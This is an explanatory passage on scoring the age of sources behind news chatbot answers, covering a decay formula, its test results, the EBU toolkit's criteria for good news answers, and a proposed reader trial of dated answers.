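Suppose a local news page from 1 June names Whitlock as mayor. The source has a reliability of 0.9, and the software gives such pages a half-life of 30 days, so *β* is about 0.0231 per day. On 1 July, the page is worth

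$$0.9 \times e^{-0.0231 \times 30} = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

After another 30 days it is worth 0.225, and after 90 days in all about 0.11.

An answer often rests on several sources. Syed and colleagues cap its confidence at the value of the weakest one:

$$C \le \min_i V_i$$

A reply that combines the June page with a 2022 report of the vote count can have a confidence of at most 0.45 on 1 July, even though the report doesn't age and is still worth 0.9. When the weakest value falls below a chosen threshold, the system doesn't answer and instead shows the words "Temporal context insufficient", followed by a request for newer data on that kind of fact. Unlike a standing notice, this message depends on the sources behind the particular answer.

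The formula fits some facts better than others. Syed and colleagues derive it for a quantity that wanders randomly around a long-run average, such as a patient's potassium level. If *κ* is the speed at which the quantity returns to its average, the value of an old measurement falls at the rate *β* = 2*κ*. They extend the idea to political events by assuming that a continuous quantity, such as diplomatic tension, drives the events.

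A mayor's identity changes suddenly rather than drifting in this way. In the example, a page published the day before the June election and read the day after it would still have a value of 0.86, although the result had made it wrong. A page from early 2023 would have a value of 0.11 after 90 days, although Whitlock was still mayor. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that exponential decay can't capture sudden changes. A rule that kept the value high until the next scheduled election and then cut it sharply would make more sense for elected offices.

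Their tests support using dates to find evidence more than using them to judge answers. On 897 questions about news, ordinary retrieval with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 45.0% accuracy. Favouring the newest passages lowered this to 38.1%, presumably because many of the questions were about earlier periods. Favouring passages close to the date in question raised it to 48.8% when the system was given the correct date, but to only 45.9% when it had to work out the date from the question.

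As an error detector, the age score had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance and below the 0.556 for the model's own confidence. It flagged 24.6% of the answers that were wrong despite high confidence (84 of 341), but it flagged 29.4% of all answers, so flagging answers at random at that rate would have caught more of the confident errors.

Syed and colleagues point out that every passage in this test had already been chosen for its relevance, which left little variation in age for the score to use. In a separate test with ordinary retrieval and the correct date for each question, answering only when the weakest evidence scored at least 0.9 raised retrieval precision from 34% to 47% but left about two-thirds of the questions unanswered. They report no test with users, so we don't know whether people would heed the message or switch to a chatbot that answers.

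### What counts as a good news answer

The EBU toolkit offers a standard that these signals could help a chatbot meet. It sets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** names, numbers, dates and quotations are right, and the facts are up to date.
- **Context:** the answer includes what the user needs to understand the issue and conveys how certain each claim is.
- **Opinion and fact:** the answer separates the two and attributes opinions to the people who hold them.
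- **Sourcing:** key claims have suitable sources that support them and that users can open and check.

Outdated information can fail more than one of the toolkit's criteria. An outdated fact fails on accuracy, and an outdated source fails on sourcing even when the model quotes it correctly. The toolkit treats chronological errors as a separate problem. In June 2025, for example, Copilot's answer described two astronauts as returning to Earth "in February", although they had landed months earlier. The toolkit also lists an overconfident tone as a failure.

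None of the checklists requires a date beside a fact or a source. That seems like an omission, since a date would let readers apply the accuracy test themselves. A good answer about Port Ellery would name the new mayor, give the date of the election and link to a report of the result. It would leave out any vote share that wasn't in the report.

Journalists' judgements of chatbot answers shaped these criteria, which are a reasonable guide to what an answer should contain. Ordinary readers may not notice when an answer meets the criteria.

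### How to test a date on readers

A trial could start with about 60 real questions on recent news. Chatbots would answer them without search, and journalists would sort the answers until they had 20 correct ones, 20 stale ones and 20 with an invented detail. Using real chatbot answers would avoid relying on deliberate errors, as earlier experiments did, and using 60 questions would make the result depend less on a few odd ones.

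Each participant would read eight answers of each type in one of three versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Undated | "Dana Whitlock is the mayor of Port Ellery." |
| Dated sentence | "As of April 2026, Dana Whitlock was the mayor of Port Ellery." |
| Dated link | The undated sentence, with a link to a page marked "April 2026" |

Each participant should see only one version, because dates on some answers could change how people read the others, as first-person hedges may have done in the medical experiment. Participants would accept, reject or look up each answer, with web search available and a small payment for being right. The researchers would also show everyone today's date, so that the trial measured how people used the dates on answers and not whether they knew the current date.

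The main result would be the share of stale answers that people accepted. Suppose that the true shares are 60% without a date and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

independent judgements. Eight judgements by one person aren't independent. If their correlation were 0.1, the researchers would need 1.7 times as many, or about 82 people per version. They would also want to compare the drop for stale answers with any drop for correct ones, which takes more people, so 200 per version would be safer.

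Showing a date could make people suspicious of every answer, so a test should include some correct answers with old dates, such as the result of the 2022 election. This would show whether people understand that an old fact can still be right.

Invented details need a separate analysis. A date gives readers no direct reason to doubt the 53.8%, and could make it more convincing by adding another specific detail. If so, dated answers might lead readers to catch more outdated claims but miss more invented details, and an average over all wrong answers would hide both effects.

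The news could also change during the trial, so the journalists would have to recheck all 60 answers on each day that people took part and drop any whose status had changed.
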